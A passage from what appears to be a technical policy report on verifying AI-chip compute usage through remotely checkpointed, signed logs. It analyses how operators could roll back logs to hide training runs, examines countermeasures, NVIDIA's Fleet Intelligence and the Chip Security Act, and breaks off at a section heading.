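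That is roughly what an operator would achieve in practice. A receiver who wants a firm upper limit needs to assume higher utilisation, since Baker and colleagues found that it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware. At 90 per cent, 10,000 H100s would need only 13 days.

Newer chips shorten the time too. NVIDIA's B200 has a peak of about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second at the same precision, so at 40 per cent of peak it does $9 \times 10^{14}$ per second. Ten thousand of them would also need 13 days, and 100,000 would need 31 hours. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve these times.

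Besides the AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, the EU has a lower one of $10^{23}$, above which the Commission's guidelines presume a model is general-purpose, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In the United States, an executive order required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. The EU may adopt that figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, recommends raising the EU's upper threshold to $10^{26}$, as Ansari reports. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

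The table uses H100s at 40 per cent of their peak. For B200s, multiply the amounts by 2.25.

| Window | Hidden by 10,000 chips | Highest threshold passed | Hidden by 100,000 chips | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ | none | $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| One day | $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{23}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| One week | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | $10^{23}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
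| 30 days | $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ | $1.04 \times 10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ (not in force) |

Setting the window between checkpoints by fleet size would make sense. An operator with 10,000 H100s would have to report every 7 hours to keep the computing in each window below 1 per cent of $10^{25}$ operations, and one with 100,000 would have to report every 42 minutes.

A developer only has to hide the part of a training run that would take it over the threshold. Suppose a run needs $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and the developer wants to declare $9.9 \times 10^{24}$. Ten thousand chips can do the undeclared $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ in about six days, which fits into a one-week window between checkpoints.

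### How hidden windows add up

Short windows do not solve the problem, because a training run can stop and resume. Developers save a model snapshot at regular intervals, since in a large cluster some chip will fail sooner or later and nobody wants to start again. The snapshot is an ordinary file outside the usage log, and rolling back the log does not affect it. An operator whose chips report every hour could therefore repeat the following steps:

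1. At noon the chips report, and the receiver accepts their checkpoints.
2. The operator loads the latest snapshot and trains until shortly before one o'clock.
3. The operator saves a new snapshot, cuts the power and restores the logs from noon.
4. The chips start up and report on time at one o'clock, with logs that have barely grown.

Reaching $10^{25}$ operations on 10,000 chips takes 29 one-day windows or 694 one-hour windows, if restarts take no time. In practice, saving the snapshot, restarting the chips and loading everything again might take five minutes. If these interruptions last $r$ seconds in each window, the time needed for $C$ operations is

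$\dfrac{C}{N \times P} \times \dfrac{W}{W - r}$.

| Window | Windows needed for $10^{25}$ operations | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 29 | 29 days |
| One hour | 758 | 32 days |
| 15 minutes | 4,167 | 43 days |
| 10 minutes | 8,333 | 58 days |
| 5 minutes | not possible | – |

If the window between checkpoints is no longer than a restart takes, there is no time for hidden work. Reports every five minutes from a million chips would come to about 260 GB a day, which a receiver could easily handle. But any network fault lasting more than a few minutes would make chips that had not been rolled back miss their deadlines. The operator would also have a good reason to find a faster way of restarting.

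Instead of training, chips could use the hidden windows to produce synthetic data for a later, fully logged run. This work is even easier to split into pieces than training, because the chips don't have to stay synchronized.

The operator could also spread the work over several sites or cloud companies, which O'Gara and colleagues list among the ways to stop a verifier from seeing the total. The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative computation behind a model, so $N$ has to include all the chips the developer can use, wherever they are.

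Petrie and Aarne suggest attaching the operation count to data instead of to the chip. Every output, such as a snapshot, would carry an estimate of all the operations that could have contributed to it, including those on other chips that supplied data. But an operator could probably remove a snapshot's count and reload the snapshot as ordinary data. To prevent this, the firmware would have to treat every large file without a count as suspect, including many that honest developers use every day.

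### Accounting for the missing time

The operator has to disguise hidden work as downtime, so the receiver can bound how much was done by counting the hours missing from each log.

Suppose $T$ is the time that has elapsed on the receiver's clock, and $L$ is the running time that the log records for the same period. A chip cannot do hidden work and logged work at once, so its hidden running time is at most

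$T - L$.

This holds for any number of windows. If 10,000 chips each log 27 days of running time in a 30-day month, three days per chip are unaccounted for. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the chips could have performed at most $1.04 \times 10^{24}$ hidden operations, about a tenth of the EU threshold. If they each log 29 days, the limit falls to $3.5 \times 10^{23}$.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar check for certificates, which are signed records that a chip produces of the AI work it has done. Each certificate would include the number of chip-hours the work took. If the verifier knows how many chips a developer has, and the developer says they ran almost continuously, the developer can account for all those hours only by handing over all the certificates. The check depends on that claim of near-continuous use, because a developer who says a third of its chips were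 idle has far more room to hide work.

Long idle periods are suspicious because they are expensive. Small amounts of downtime are normal, but they add up across a large fleet. If 100,000 chips are each off for 1 per cent of the year, the missing time is enough for $1.26 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The operator could use it by secretly running a thousand chips at a time all year, rotating them so that no chip stands out, or by secretly running the whole fleet for less than four days. A receiver that checks each chip separately could miss both, so it has to add up the missing time across the fleet.

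The calculation also assumes that the chip measures its running time correctly. If the operator makes a chip's clock run 10 per cent fast, the chip will log 24 hours of running time after less than 22 hours of work, leaving the operator more than two hours a day to use in secret. Baker and colleagues mention overclocking as a problem for this kind of accounting. O'Gara and colleagues suggest calibrated real-time clocks for AI chips, but warn that attackers might change a clock's speed by altering the temperature or interfering with the power supply. The receiver can at least compare the chip's clock with its own whenever the chip has run without a restart between two reports. There is a problem if the chip's time since boot has grown by 66 minutes while the receiver's clock has advanced by 60.

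### Checking whether a chip was really off

Power records can be used to test a claim that a chip was off. Baker and colleagues propose putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server, and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and video cameras. For this test, the meters only have to show whether the chip was on. Working out how many operations it performed would be difficult, because the relationship between power use and operations depends on the type of work, the temperature, the clock speed and the age of the hardware.

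This also avoids Ansari's general objection that power monitoring cannot tell AI training from climate simulations or other heavy computing. The difference doesn't matter here, because a chip that was supposedly off should not have been doing either.

One meter for the whole site would be cheap, but it would miss small-scale cheating. A thousand hidden chips among 100,000 would raise the site's power use by about 1 per cent, and ordinary changes in load could easily mask that. Metering every chip would give much better evidence, but Baker and colleagues point out that it may require changes to server design. A compromise is to meter each server. A server often holds eight AI chips, so its meter would show clearly if all eight were running but less clearly if only one was.

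An operator could bypass the meters with hidden cables or an unmetered backup generator. Inspectors would have to look for these. They could also compare the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat.

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's records provide another check. Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses AI chips for billing, and some also record power draw (Heim et al., *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). If a developer claims that its chips were off for a week, a bill for chip use that week would be evidence against the claim. The check fails if the cloud company is helping the developer cheat, or if the developer owns the data centre.

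### Charging for the worst case

If power records are missing or disputed, the receiver can reserve, at each checkpoint, all the work the chip could do before the next checkpoint is due. If the next report shows that the chip has run without a restart, the receiver replaces the reservation with the meter reading. If the chip has restarted without a satisfactory explanation, the receiver counts the whole reservation as used.

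Petrie's offline licensing design has a similar rule. Each licence allows a chip a certain number of clock cycles, and the chip loses any unused cycles when the power goes off. His example licence is for $10^{15}$ cycles, which is 5.8 days of running time at two billion cycles per second. If the power went off just after the chip started a new licence, the owner would lose almost all of that time.

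One design keeps a list of used licences in protected memory on the chip. Without such memory, the operator could use one reservation several times. Suppose a chip reserves six hours of work, with a week until its next checkpoint. The operator runs it for six hours, restores the log from just after the reservation, and runs it for another six. The restored log has no record of the first six hours, so the chip treats the reservation as unused. The reservation therefore has to cover all the work the chip could do before the next checkpoint, however often it restarts. If the checkpoint report is late, the amount of work counted has to grow with the delay.

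The receiver also needs reliable evidence of whether a chip has restarted. The time since boot provides some, if the chip's clock is accurate. Baker and colleagues suggest another method that doesn't need a clock. When the chip starts, the verifier sends it a password, which the chip keeps only in its working memory. If the chip can return the password later, it has had power the whole time. The verifier and the chip both encrypt the password before sending it, so the operator cannot copy it. The firmware must never write the password to disk.

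The longer the window, the harsher this is on honest operators. Suppose each of 10,000 chips has one ordinary restart a month. With hourly checkpoints, the receiver counts at most $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations a month against the operator, though these may never have happened. With weekly checkpoints, it counts up to $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ a month, and these operations alone could pass $10^{25}$ in just over four months.

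The receiver could reduce the charge by subtracting the running time that the log records, because hidden and logged work cannot overlap. An ordinary crash would then add little to the charge, but real downtime would still count as work. Over ten months, ten thousand chips that are off for three days a month would be charged with more than $10^{25}$ operations they never performed.

The receiver has to count even a planned shutdown as possible computing time. The chip can send a final report before it shuts down, but the operator can then restart it from an earlier state that has no record of the shutdown. For an operator with a lot of downtime, the receiver's total would be a safe upper limit but a poor estimate of how much computing took place.

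### Contact at every boot

The receiver can distinguish downtime from hidden work if the chip refuses to work until it has made contact. Petrie's off-switch design has the necessary parts. Adapted for a usage log, it could work like this:

1. The chip starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. The operator sends the receiver this number, with a signed report of the log state that the chip has loaded.
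3. The receiver checks the report, records the restart, and signs an allowance that is valid only for that random number.
4. The chip checks the signature and works until it has used up the allowance. It then sends a checkpoint and asks for another.

If the operator cuts the power, the chip loses the random number and the rest of the allowance. The old allowance is useless after the restart, because the chip generates a new number. To do more work, the operator has to contact the receiver again, which records another restart. The operator can therefore hide at most one allowance of work for each recorded restart.

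Suppose the allowance is one hour of running time, and 10,000 chips each restart once in a month. The operator can hide at most $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, even if the chips were off for three days. Time accounting would allow 72 times as much, because it cannot rule out hidden work during the downtime. To hide $10^{25}$ operations, the operator would have to restart every chip about 694 times, and the receiver would have a record of each restart.

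For this to work, the receiver must grant only one allowance at a time. An operator who collected a hundred one-hour allowances in advance could hide a hundred hours of work with one restart. Petrie discusses the same risk with licences and suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. If several receivers can grant allowances, they have to share their records, or the operator could get an allowance from each.

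The random numbers also have to be unpredictable. If the operator could make a chip generate the same number twice, an old licence would work again. Petrie suggests using 128-bit numbers and combining several sources of randomness, so that an attacker would have to interfere with all of them. He estimates that after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an earlier one is about $10^{-25}$.

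The serious drawback is that the chip won't work without contact with the receiver. If the receiver's computers are down when a data centre recovers from a power cut, thousands of functional chips will sit idle. Petrie recommends making licences valid for long enough, perhaps several days, to restore communication by another route. But a longer allowance lets the operator hide more computing. With three-day allowances, 100,000 chips could do $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ operations and then lose the records of all of them in a single claimed power failure.

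Baker and colleagues describe a softer version in which chips share their certificates periodically and lose only some of their functions if no confirmation arrives in time. For example, a chip might keep serving an existing model but refuse to exchange data with other chips at the speeds that large training runs need. This would protect a company's customers from an outage at the receiver, but the receiver could still interrupt the company's work, which is a much greater power than collecting log heads.

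### Random requests and grace periods

If reports are due on the hour, the operator knows when to stop the hidden work and restore the logs. Requesting reports at random times makes little difference if the operator has half an hour to answer, because that is enough time to save a snapshot, restart the chip from the old log and reply.

Random requests help only if the deadline for answering is shorter than the time a restart takes. With a one-minute deadline, the operator must either let the chip answer from its current log, which puts the hidden work on record, or leave the request unanswered. Baker and colleagues mention using randomly timed requests with a short deadline to show that the required firmware stays on the chip between inspections.

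Suppose the receiver contacts each chip about once an hour, at independent random times. One chip has a 37 per cent chance of receiving no request in the next hour, and the chance that ten chips all receive none is about 1 in 22,000. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, there would be a request every 0.36 seconds on average, so the operator couldn't find an hour without requests for a training run that uses all of them.

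The operator could still ignore every request and claim that the chips were off. But that claim covers specific minutes, so a power meter or an inspector can check it. It would also be hard to explain why a cluster stops responding every hour and resumes just in time for its report.

The receiver should set a maximum length for the random intervals between requests. Without one, if requests come once an hour on average, nearly 2 per cent of the intervals will be longer than four hours.

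Grace periods lengthen the offline window too. If a chip has to report hourly but a receiver accepts reports up to a day late, the window is 25 hours. Ten thousand chips could hide $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in that time, 25 times as much as they could in one hour. An operator could use the full grace period every time, so the receiver would have to limit how often a site can use it. Honest operators would need it mainly for occasional network faults, which tend to affect all the chips at a site together.

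### Sites without a network connection

Some data centres have an air gap, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Examples include military and intelligence sites, but AI developers may also want an air gap to protect their models from theft. O'Gara and colleagues ask how checks on a chip's location could work at such sites, but leave the question open. Baker and colleagues note that random requests with short deadlines may be incompatible with an air gap.

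A data diode, a hardware link that lets data out but physically cannot let any in, might be acceptable at some of these sites. The chips could report through it every minute, but the receiver could not send them a challenge or a receipt. Without a challenge, the operator could send every report a week late and the receiver would not notice. A secure clock in the chip would expose the delay, or somebody could carry a new challenge into the site every few days.

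Couriers could also carry the challenges in and the reports out. Petrie suggests transporting storage devices by hand as an emergency method for his licences. The reports and proofs for 10,000 chips would be easy to carry, since they take up about 9 MB, but the time between visits is a problem. With weekly visits, an operator with 10,000 chips could hide $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations each time, and would pass $10^{25}$ in a little over four weeks. This may not matter much for a small classified cluster, since a hundred H100s would need almost eight years to reach that total.

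Requiring contact at every boot would be impractical with couriers, because a chip that crashed the day after a visit would sit idle for almost a week.

It might be better to place a sealed receiver inside the site. It could collect checkpoints every hour over the site's own network and keep them in memory that the operator cannot reset. Inspectors would visit a few times a year to read the latest heads from the receiver. The chips would have a one-hour offline window even if inspectors came only once a quarter. The receiver could also grant allowances at boot, so an air-gapped chip wouldn't have to wait for a courier.

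Nobody seems to have built such a device for AI chip logs, but nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors read monitoring equipment on site while the facility's owner supervises. The owner could also open a random sample of the devices to check that they contain nothing unauthorised.

Security then depends on the device's seal. If the operator can open the device and restore an old copy of its memory, the original rollback problem returns, with one device to attack instead of thousands of chips. The device would need a battery to detect tampering when the power is off, and preferably a camera pointed at it. Both sides would also have to trust the device's design, since the site's owner would worry that it could leak secrets and the inspectors would worry that the owner had helped to build it.

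### How long until somebody notices

The offline window determines how much work an operator can hide permanently. The delay in discovering a rollback that the heads do expose is separate and includes waiting for the next report, sending it to the receiver, comparing the heads, and waiting for a person to look at the result.

The table gives four examples for 10,000 H100s. The last column shows how much work the chips could do between a rollback and its discovery.

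| Arrangement | Offline window | Longest delay | Work during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly reports, checked at once | 1 hour | 1 hour | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Hourly reports, checked once a month | 1 hour | 30 days | $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Weekly courier with a three-day journey | 7 days | 10 days | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Sealed device with hourly reports, read every 90 days | 1 hour | 90 days | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

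A sealed device that inspectors read every 90 days lets the operator hide far less computing than a weekly courier does, but a rollback can go unnoticed for nine times as long. Human delays can matter as much as technical ones. If the receiver's software raises an alarm at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday, 100,000 chips can do another $8.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations in that time.

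A 90-day delay could be acceptable for an annual audit of past training, but not for a rule that applies during training. Freshfields explains that the EU AI Act may require a developer to notify the Commission before training is complete, if the developer can reasonably foresee that the model will pass the threshold. With a 90-day delay, the developer could finish the model and release it before an inspector read the heads.

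How much the delay matters also depends on the operator. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between covert adversaries, who will spend a lot to defeat a mechanism but want to avoid discovery, and open adversaries, who do not care whether they are discovered. The prospect of discovery three months later may deter a covert adversary, but an open one could use those three months to continue computing.

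## Reporting channels that AI chips have or may get

Remote checkpointing needs a chip that can sign reports and a connection to a receiver that stores them. As of December 2026, some NVIDIA data-centre chips have most of this through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA runs for the owners and users of its chips. NVIDIA introduced it as a way to find overheating and failing hardware, and has since begun to use it against smuggling. The service's public documentation does not describe any usage record that the chip itself signs.

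### What Fleet Intelligence sends

The customer installs an agent, a small open-source program, on each host computer. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it streams readings to NVIDIA's cloud service but doesn't change the machine's configuration. According to NVIDIA's introductory page for the agent (2026), the readings include power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory use and errors. Some of these are similar to the quantities O'Gara and colleagues would use to tell what a chip is doing.

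The readings pass through software on the operator's computer before they reach the cloud. NVIDIA's *Architecture* traces their path from the chip to its driver, then through two layers of management software to the agent. The operator controls the computer that runs all of these programs except the chip's firmware. pkg.go.dev (2026), a public catalogue of software written in Go, shows that the agent also exports its health data from an ordinary database on that computer.

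The operator can change how often the agent reports and what it includes. NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists these settings among others:

| Setting | Default | What the operator can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Sending health data | Every minute | Every second to every 24 hours |
| Metrics in the reports | Included | Leave them out |
| Retries after a failed transmission | 3 | Any number, including none |
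| Data kept on the host | 24 hours | One minute or longer |
| Attestation | Every 24 hours | Every five minutes, less often, or never |

By default, each transmission covers only the previous minute of metrics. If the network fails for an hour, the agent apparently doesn't send the missing readings when the connection returns, unless the operator has set transmissions to cover a longer period. An accidental outage would then leave the same gap in the cloud record as an operator stopping the agent for an hour.

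Restoring an old copy of the host's disk does not remove readings that have already reached the cloud. The service stores them there for 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Sending the readings themselves therefore protects against rollback better than sending log heads, because the receiver has the history and not just a commitment to it. However, it also lets NVIDIA see all the readings. The customer can change the retention period, so a regulator who relied on the service would want control of that setting.

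For machines without a network connection, the agent can write its readings to files. The operator chooses a folder, a duration and a text format (CSV or JSON). NVIDIA's *Usage* does not mention any signature on these files, and without one the operator could change a reading in a text editor. Files carried out of an air-gapped site by courier would therefore give an inspector much weaker evidence than signed checkpoints would.

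### What the chip signs

Attestation is the one part of the service that uses a key in the chip. It works in three steps:

1. The agent obtains a nonce, which serves as the challenge.
2. The chip supplies measurements of its firmware and configuration, signed under a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA.
3. The agent sends these to an NVIDIA server, which compares them with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

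The record of this exchange has fields for the chip's architecture, certificate, driver version, nonce and signed evidence, according to pkg.go.dev. Sample output from NVIDIA's separate attestation tool also gives the firmware version. There is no field for hours run or operations performed, and NVIDIA describes the evidence as a check on the chip's identity and configuration.

NVIDIA's public documentation doesn't mention a cumulative usage total signed by the chip, a usage counter that survives a restart, or anything that ties one report to the one before, such as a log size or the hash of an earlier report. The hardware might have an undocumented feature of this kind, but an outside receiver would have no way to use it.

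Since version 1.5, customers have been able to download an inventory report as a PDF with NVIDIA's digital signature, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. The signature shows that the PDF came from NVIDIA and that nobody has edited it since. It can't show that the host sent true readings, so the report is further from a signed usage record than it looks.

An operator could therefore hide use from Fleet Intelligence without rollback, by altering the agent to report 5 per cent utilisation for a chip running at full speed. The daily attestation would presumably still pass, because the chip's firmware is genuine and NVIDIA does not describe any check on the agent.

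Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for the chips that most of the literature discusses. At its general release, the service supported Hopper, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Version 1.4 added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace data-centre chips. But attestation within the service works only on Blackwell and later, and NVIDIA's installation instructions further limit it to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode. In that mode, the chip protects a customer's data from the host. The exclusion of Hopper seems to come from the service and not from the H100, since the sample output of the separate tool includes evidence from a Hopper chip.

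Turning this into remote checkpointing would require new firmware that keeps the usage log and includes its size, root and meter reading in the signed evidence. NVIDIA's server would also have to store these values and compare each report with the last. At the default interval of 24 hours, an operator with ten thousand Blackwell B200s could still hide up to $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations between reports, again assuming 40 per cent of peak speed. The agent allows intervals as short as five minutes, which would leave almost no time for hidden work because the restart assumed in the earlier estimates takes about that long.

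### From an optional tool to a requirement

When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that installation was optional and that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that NVIDIA had confirmed the software could indicate which country a chip was in. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that the software does this by timing messages between the chip and NVIDIA's servers, with accuracy similar to looking up the location of an internet address.

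NVIDIA made the service generally available for free in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA later began requiring cloud companies in the region to enrol to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Other customers could still decline, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software.

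On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery. NVIDIA says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

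It is unclear how strict the requirement will be. NVIDIA has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company also gave no start date or explanation of how it would verify locations during an audit. The important question for a usage log would be whether customers may still turn off attestation or leave out metrics, as the standard settings allow.

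NVIDIA is also the only party that receives the reports, and it sells the chips. If it extended Fleet Intelligence to cover usage, the Commerce Department would have good reason to collect log heads itself.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced American AI chips sold abroad. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Commerce Department would put the verification in place, and chip makers would have to report credible information that their products have been diverted. The department would also have to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

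The bill doesn't prescribe one technology. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals that a chip sends when it connects. The signals would be the hardest to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, concluded that they would also be the cheapest. But a company that complied through inspections or sworn statements wouldn't have to build a signed reporting channel.

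Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a signal can show where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds, for example, must come from within 1,500 kilometres. The operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless another device has the chip's key.

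In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's location requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the bill's House sponsors, later said that NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. He said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm it. The dispute concerns only location, so even if Foster is right, that is little evidence of whether NVIDIA could add a trustworthy usage log.

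The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final text, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the text had changed little. The bill was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

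### A location and a history

Location is easier to report than usage because the chip doesn't have to keep a history. A server sends a new challenge, times the reply and stores the result. If the operator restores last month's disk, the next reply still shows where the chip is today. A usage total, however, covers everything the chip has done since the log began, so the receiver has to check whether part of that history is missing.

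A chip could pass every location check while its owner used it in an undeclared training run. Location doesn't identify the customer either. As TecnoAndroid points out, a company can rent computing abroad without importing any components, and Commerce Department rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. A usage log would help with these rules only if its entries also recorded who ran each job, and that information would normally come unverified from the operator.

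The two kinds of report could still share most of their equipment. Both need a private key in the chip, a new challenge for each request, and a server that stores the results. The log size, root, meter reading and time since boot would add 56 bytes to a signed location reply.

The chip should probably not send the checkpoint and its answer to the location request in the same message, though. Before it signs a checkpoint, it has to save its log to the operator's disk. If that takes five milliseconds, the delay alone would make the chip seem up to 750 kilometres further away. It could answer the location request at once and send the checkpoint a moment later, or report the most recent head it had already saved.

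### Who keeps the record

Researchers have proposed records that would reveal much more than Fleet Intelligence does, mostly for agreements between states or rules on large training runs. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Petrie and Aarne propose a separate trusted processor beside each AI chip. Yonadav Shavit's earlier *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes combining a record in the chip with physical inspection.

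None of these depends on remote checkpointing, but each has to keep its evidence somewhere.

| Proposal | Where the record is made | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' workload certificates | In the AI chip | The developer, until it hands them to the verifier |
| Shavit's training transcripts | Hashes of model weights in the chip, details of the training run on the developer's computers | The chip keeps the hashes, the developer keeps the rest |
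| Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | In a trusted processor beside the AI chip | That processor, in memory on the site |
| Network taps | In a device attached to the network | The tap or verifier keeps signed hashes, the developer keeps the data |

### Certificates and transcripts

Workload certificates, a chip's signed records of its AI work, are of limited use unless the developer hands over all of them. Counting chip-hours can confirm that none are missing only if the chips were busy almost all the time. Checkpointing is another way to find missing certificates. Each chip would add every certificate to its usage log and report the log head. If the head covered 40 certificates and the developer produced only 39, the verifier would know one was missing, no matter how long the developer said its chips had been idle.

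For remote checkpointing to work, the chip would have to make log entries during a job, not just issue a certificate at the end. Otherwise, a 60-day training run would add nothing to the log until it finished. The operator could save a model snapshot on the last day, cut the power, and restore the log from before the run without contradicting any checkpoint. If the chip made an entry at the start of the job and another every hour, the operator could erase only the record of work done since the last accepted checkpoint.

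In Shavit's design, the chip occasionally stores a hash of the model weights in its memory. The developer keeps a training transcript, which includes the training data, the settings and a series of model snapshots. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared training run produced each stored hash. They can repeat parts of the run to check the transcript. A hash with no matching transcript is evidence of training that the developer did not declare.

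Random sampling works well if the undeclared run used many chips. Suppose it used 1,000 out of 100,000, and each of those 1,000 still holds a hash from the run. Inspectors who examined 230 chips at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those hashes.

With checkpointing, the chips could put these hashes in their usage logs, and the receiver would collect heads from all 100,000 chips instead of visiting 230. The developer would have to provide the log entries as well as the transcripts. Inspectors would still need to visit some chips to check them for tampering, but they wouldn't have to visit as often to read the records.

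If the hashes were stored on the operator's disk instead of in the chip's protected memory, the operator could erase them before the chip reported them. For example, if a chip hashed the weights at ten past the hour and reported on the hour, the operator would have 50 minutes to erase the hash. Reporting each hash as soon as the chip made it would leave less time, although the operator could still block the message. If a chip has some protected memory, it would be better to use both that memory and the disk.

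### Devices beside the chip

Petrie and Aarne's trusted processor would sit with the AI chip in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. It would monitor what the chip does and could enforce rules on it. They call the guarantees flexible because the rules could change over time. Since the processor is separate from the AI chip, a manufacturer could presumably make it with an older process that still supports embedded flash. It would then have a monotonic counter and could reject an old copy of its log.

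This makes checkpointing less necessary for detecting ordinary rollback, but checkpoints would still limit the damage if somebody broke into the enclosure. If an attacker extracts the signing key in June, they can then forge entries that look genuine, but they can't rewrite May's log without contradicting the May heads that receivers already hold. An investigator reading months of detailed records after an incident could also use the heads to check whether the records on the site were complete up to the last checkpoint.

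The design would have to add a regular outside connection for checkpoints, because a processor that enforces rules on the spot can work for long periods without one. At a site that forbids such a connection, the local receiver described earlier could collect the heads.

A network tap is a device that copies or inspects traffic between servers. It could hash the traffic and sign the hashes, which would commit the developer to particular data without revealing the data to the verifier. The developer would later give some of the data to a facility that both sides trust, which could check the data against the hashes and repeat part of the computation.

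The amount of data to store is a problem. A link running at 400 gigabits per second carries 180 terabytes an hour, or about 130 petabytes in 30 days. If inspectors collected the tap's hashes once a month and only then chose what to examine, the developer would have to store the whole month's data. With hourly checkpoints, the receiver could choose a random sample as soon as it accepted each head. The developer would keep the sample and the list of hashes, and could delete the rest of that hour's data. The receiver would have to choose the sample after the checkpoint, because an operator who knew it in advance could send false data outside the sample.

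The tap would need its own append-only log, and each signed report would include the log's size and root. The tap would also need protection against rollback, but it is easier to include a battery and protected memory in a purpose-built device than in an AI chip.

Comparing the two logs would expose some rollbacks that the chip's heads and meter readings cannot. Suppose an operator trains a model on a thousand chips from noon to one o'clock, then rolls back their logs to show that the chips were off. If the tap recorded heavy traffic between the same servers during that hour, the chips' logs are false. The tap would miss a job that ran entirely within one server, and an operator could try to bypass it by connecting the servers with another cable. Training on thousands of chips would be much harder to hide from the tap, because the servers have to exchange large amounts of data throughout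 the run.

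## Acting on detection, and how it compares with prevention

When a receiver's software flags a chip, someone has to decide whether to call the operator, send an inspector or accuse a company of hiding a training run. That decision depends on how strong the evidence is and how often honest operators trigger the same flag.

### What each signal proves

The best evidence is a pair of heads with the same log size and different roots, both signed by one chip. Anyone with the chip's public key can check the signatures, and no single append-only log could have produced both heads. If the key never left the chip and the firmware is genuine, then either somebody restarted the chip from an old state or two copies of its logging process ran at once. The pair doesn't show who did this, why they did it, or what the missing entries contained.

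A log that shrinks is almost as good evidence, but outsiders have to trust the receiver about the order of events. Suppose a regulator holds heads for 850 and 1,000 entries from the same chip. They show a rollback only if the chip signed the 1,000-entry head first. The regulator knows the order because it sent the challenges, but a court or another government doesn't, and a dishonest regulator could swap the dates.

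The receiver could fix this by hashing the last report it accepted together with a new random number, and using the result as the next challenge. The chip's signature on the 850-entry head would then cover a value that nobody could have computed before the 1,000-entry report existed. If the receiver published that report and the random number, anyone could confirm that the chip signed the 850-entry head after the 1,000-entry one.

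Other signals prove much less:

| Signal | What it shows, if the key and firmware are sound | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two signed roots for one log size | Somebody restored or copied the chip's state | Restored backup |
| Smaller log after a larger one | Somebody restored the chip's state | Restored backup, lost disk write |
| Larger log without a valid proof | Nothing yet; the chip should sign its root at the earlier size | Faulty host software |
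| Restart with unexplained missing time | The chip had an opportunity to do hidden work | Crash, maintenance |
| No report | Nothing about use | Network fault, broken or stolen chip |

An operator who restores the log to exactly the last accepted checkpoint produces only the last two.

### Innocent causes

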